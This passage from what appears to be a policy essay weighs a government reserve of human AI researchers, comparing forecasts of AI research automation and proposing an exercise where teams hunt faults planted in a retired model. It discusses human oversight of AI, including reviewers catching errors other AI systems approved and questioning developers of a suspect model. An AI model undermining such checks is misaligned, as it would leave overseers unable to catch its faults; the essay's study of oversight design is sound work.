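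The case for recruiting researchers also depends on how long people will remain better than agents at judging what to investigate. Forecasters disagree widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

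Full automation requires more than matching the best AI researchers, so the two dates are not strictly comparable, but they still help estimate how long a reserve of researchers might last. The table counts from December 2026 and treats Patel's forecast as the end of 2028 and Erdil's as the start of 2040.

| Time to set up the reserve | Useful life under Patel's forecast | Useful life under Erdil's forecast |
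|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 12.5 years |
| 18 months | 6 months | 11.5 years |

A year's delay would use up two-thirds of the reserve's useful life under Patel's forecast but only 8% under Erdil's. If Patel is right, the government should start with appointments that existing law allows and choose people who need almost no training. If Erdil is right, the government can wait for Congress to pass a law with proper funding and job protection, and members will need years of refresher training.

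A reserve with a short useful life can still be a good investment, because faster AI progress probably also makes an emergency more likely. If the chance of a crisis were 10% each year, a reserve that lasted 12.5 years would be activated 1.25 times on average. One that lasted 18 months would be activated 0.15 times on average, or 0.75 times if the yearly chance were 50%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The 18-month reserve would also cost much less in total because it would be maintained for less time.

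Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029, so even an official who accepted Erdil's whole forecast would have reason to get a small group ready soon. The most extreme projection, which leaves no time for a slow start, comes from Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and got near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

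A reserve would still be useful for checking and advice after any of these dates. Officials may want an independent person to question the developer of a suspect model even after AI is better than people at research. A reserve that began with researchers could gradually replace them with investigators and specialists in other fields.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The case for giving agents this work would be much stronger if independent experts began to accept their answers to open research questions across dozens of papers instead of two. It would be stronger still if agents reliably found faults that researchers had planted in an unfamiliar model, and their repairs still held months later in ordinary use. Faster progress on benchmarks alone should count for less, because it mostly reflects tasks that a computer can score.

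The case for human reserves would be stronger if human reviewers kept catching serious errors that other AI systems had approved, and weaker if they mostly agreed with what the agents told them, because their review would then add delay without providing a real check.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A company and a government agency could still run an exercise to compare agents with and without human help. They could hide 20 faults in a retired model and give copies to three teams with equal computing power: agents alone, agents with five company staff, and agents with the same staff and five reservists. After 14 days and again after 60, they would count the faults each team had found and its false alarms. If the third team did no better than the second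 even after 60 days, the money for that kind of reservist would be better spent on computing power or checking tools.
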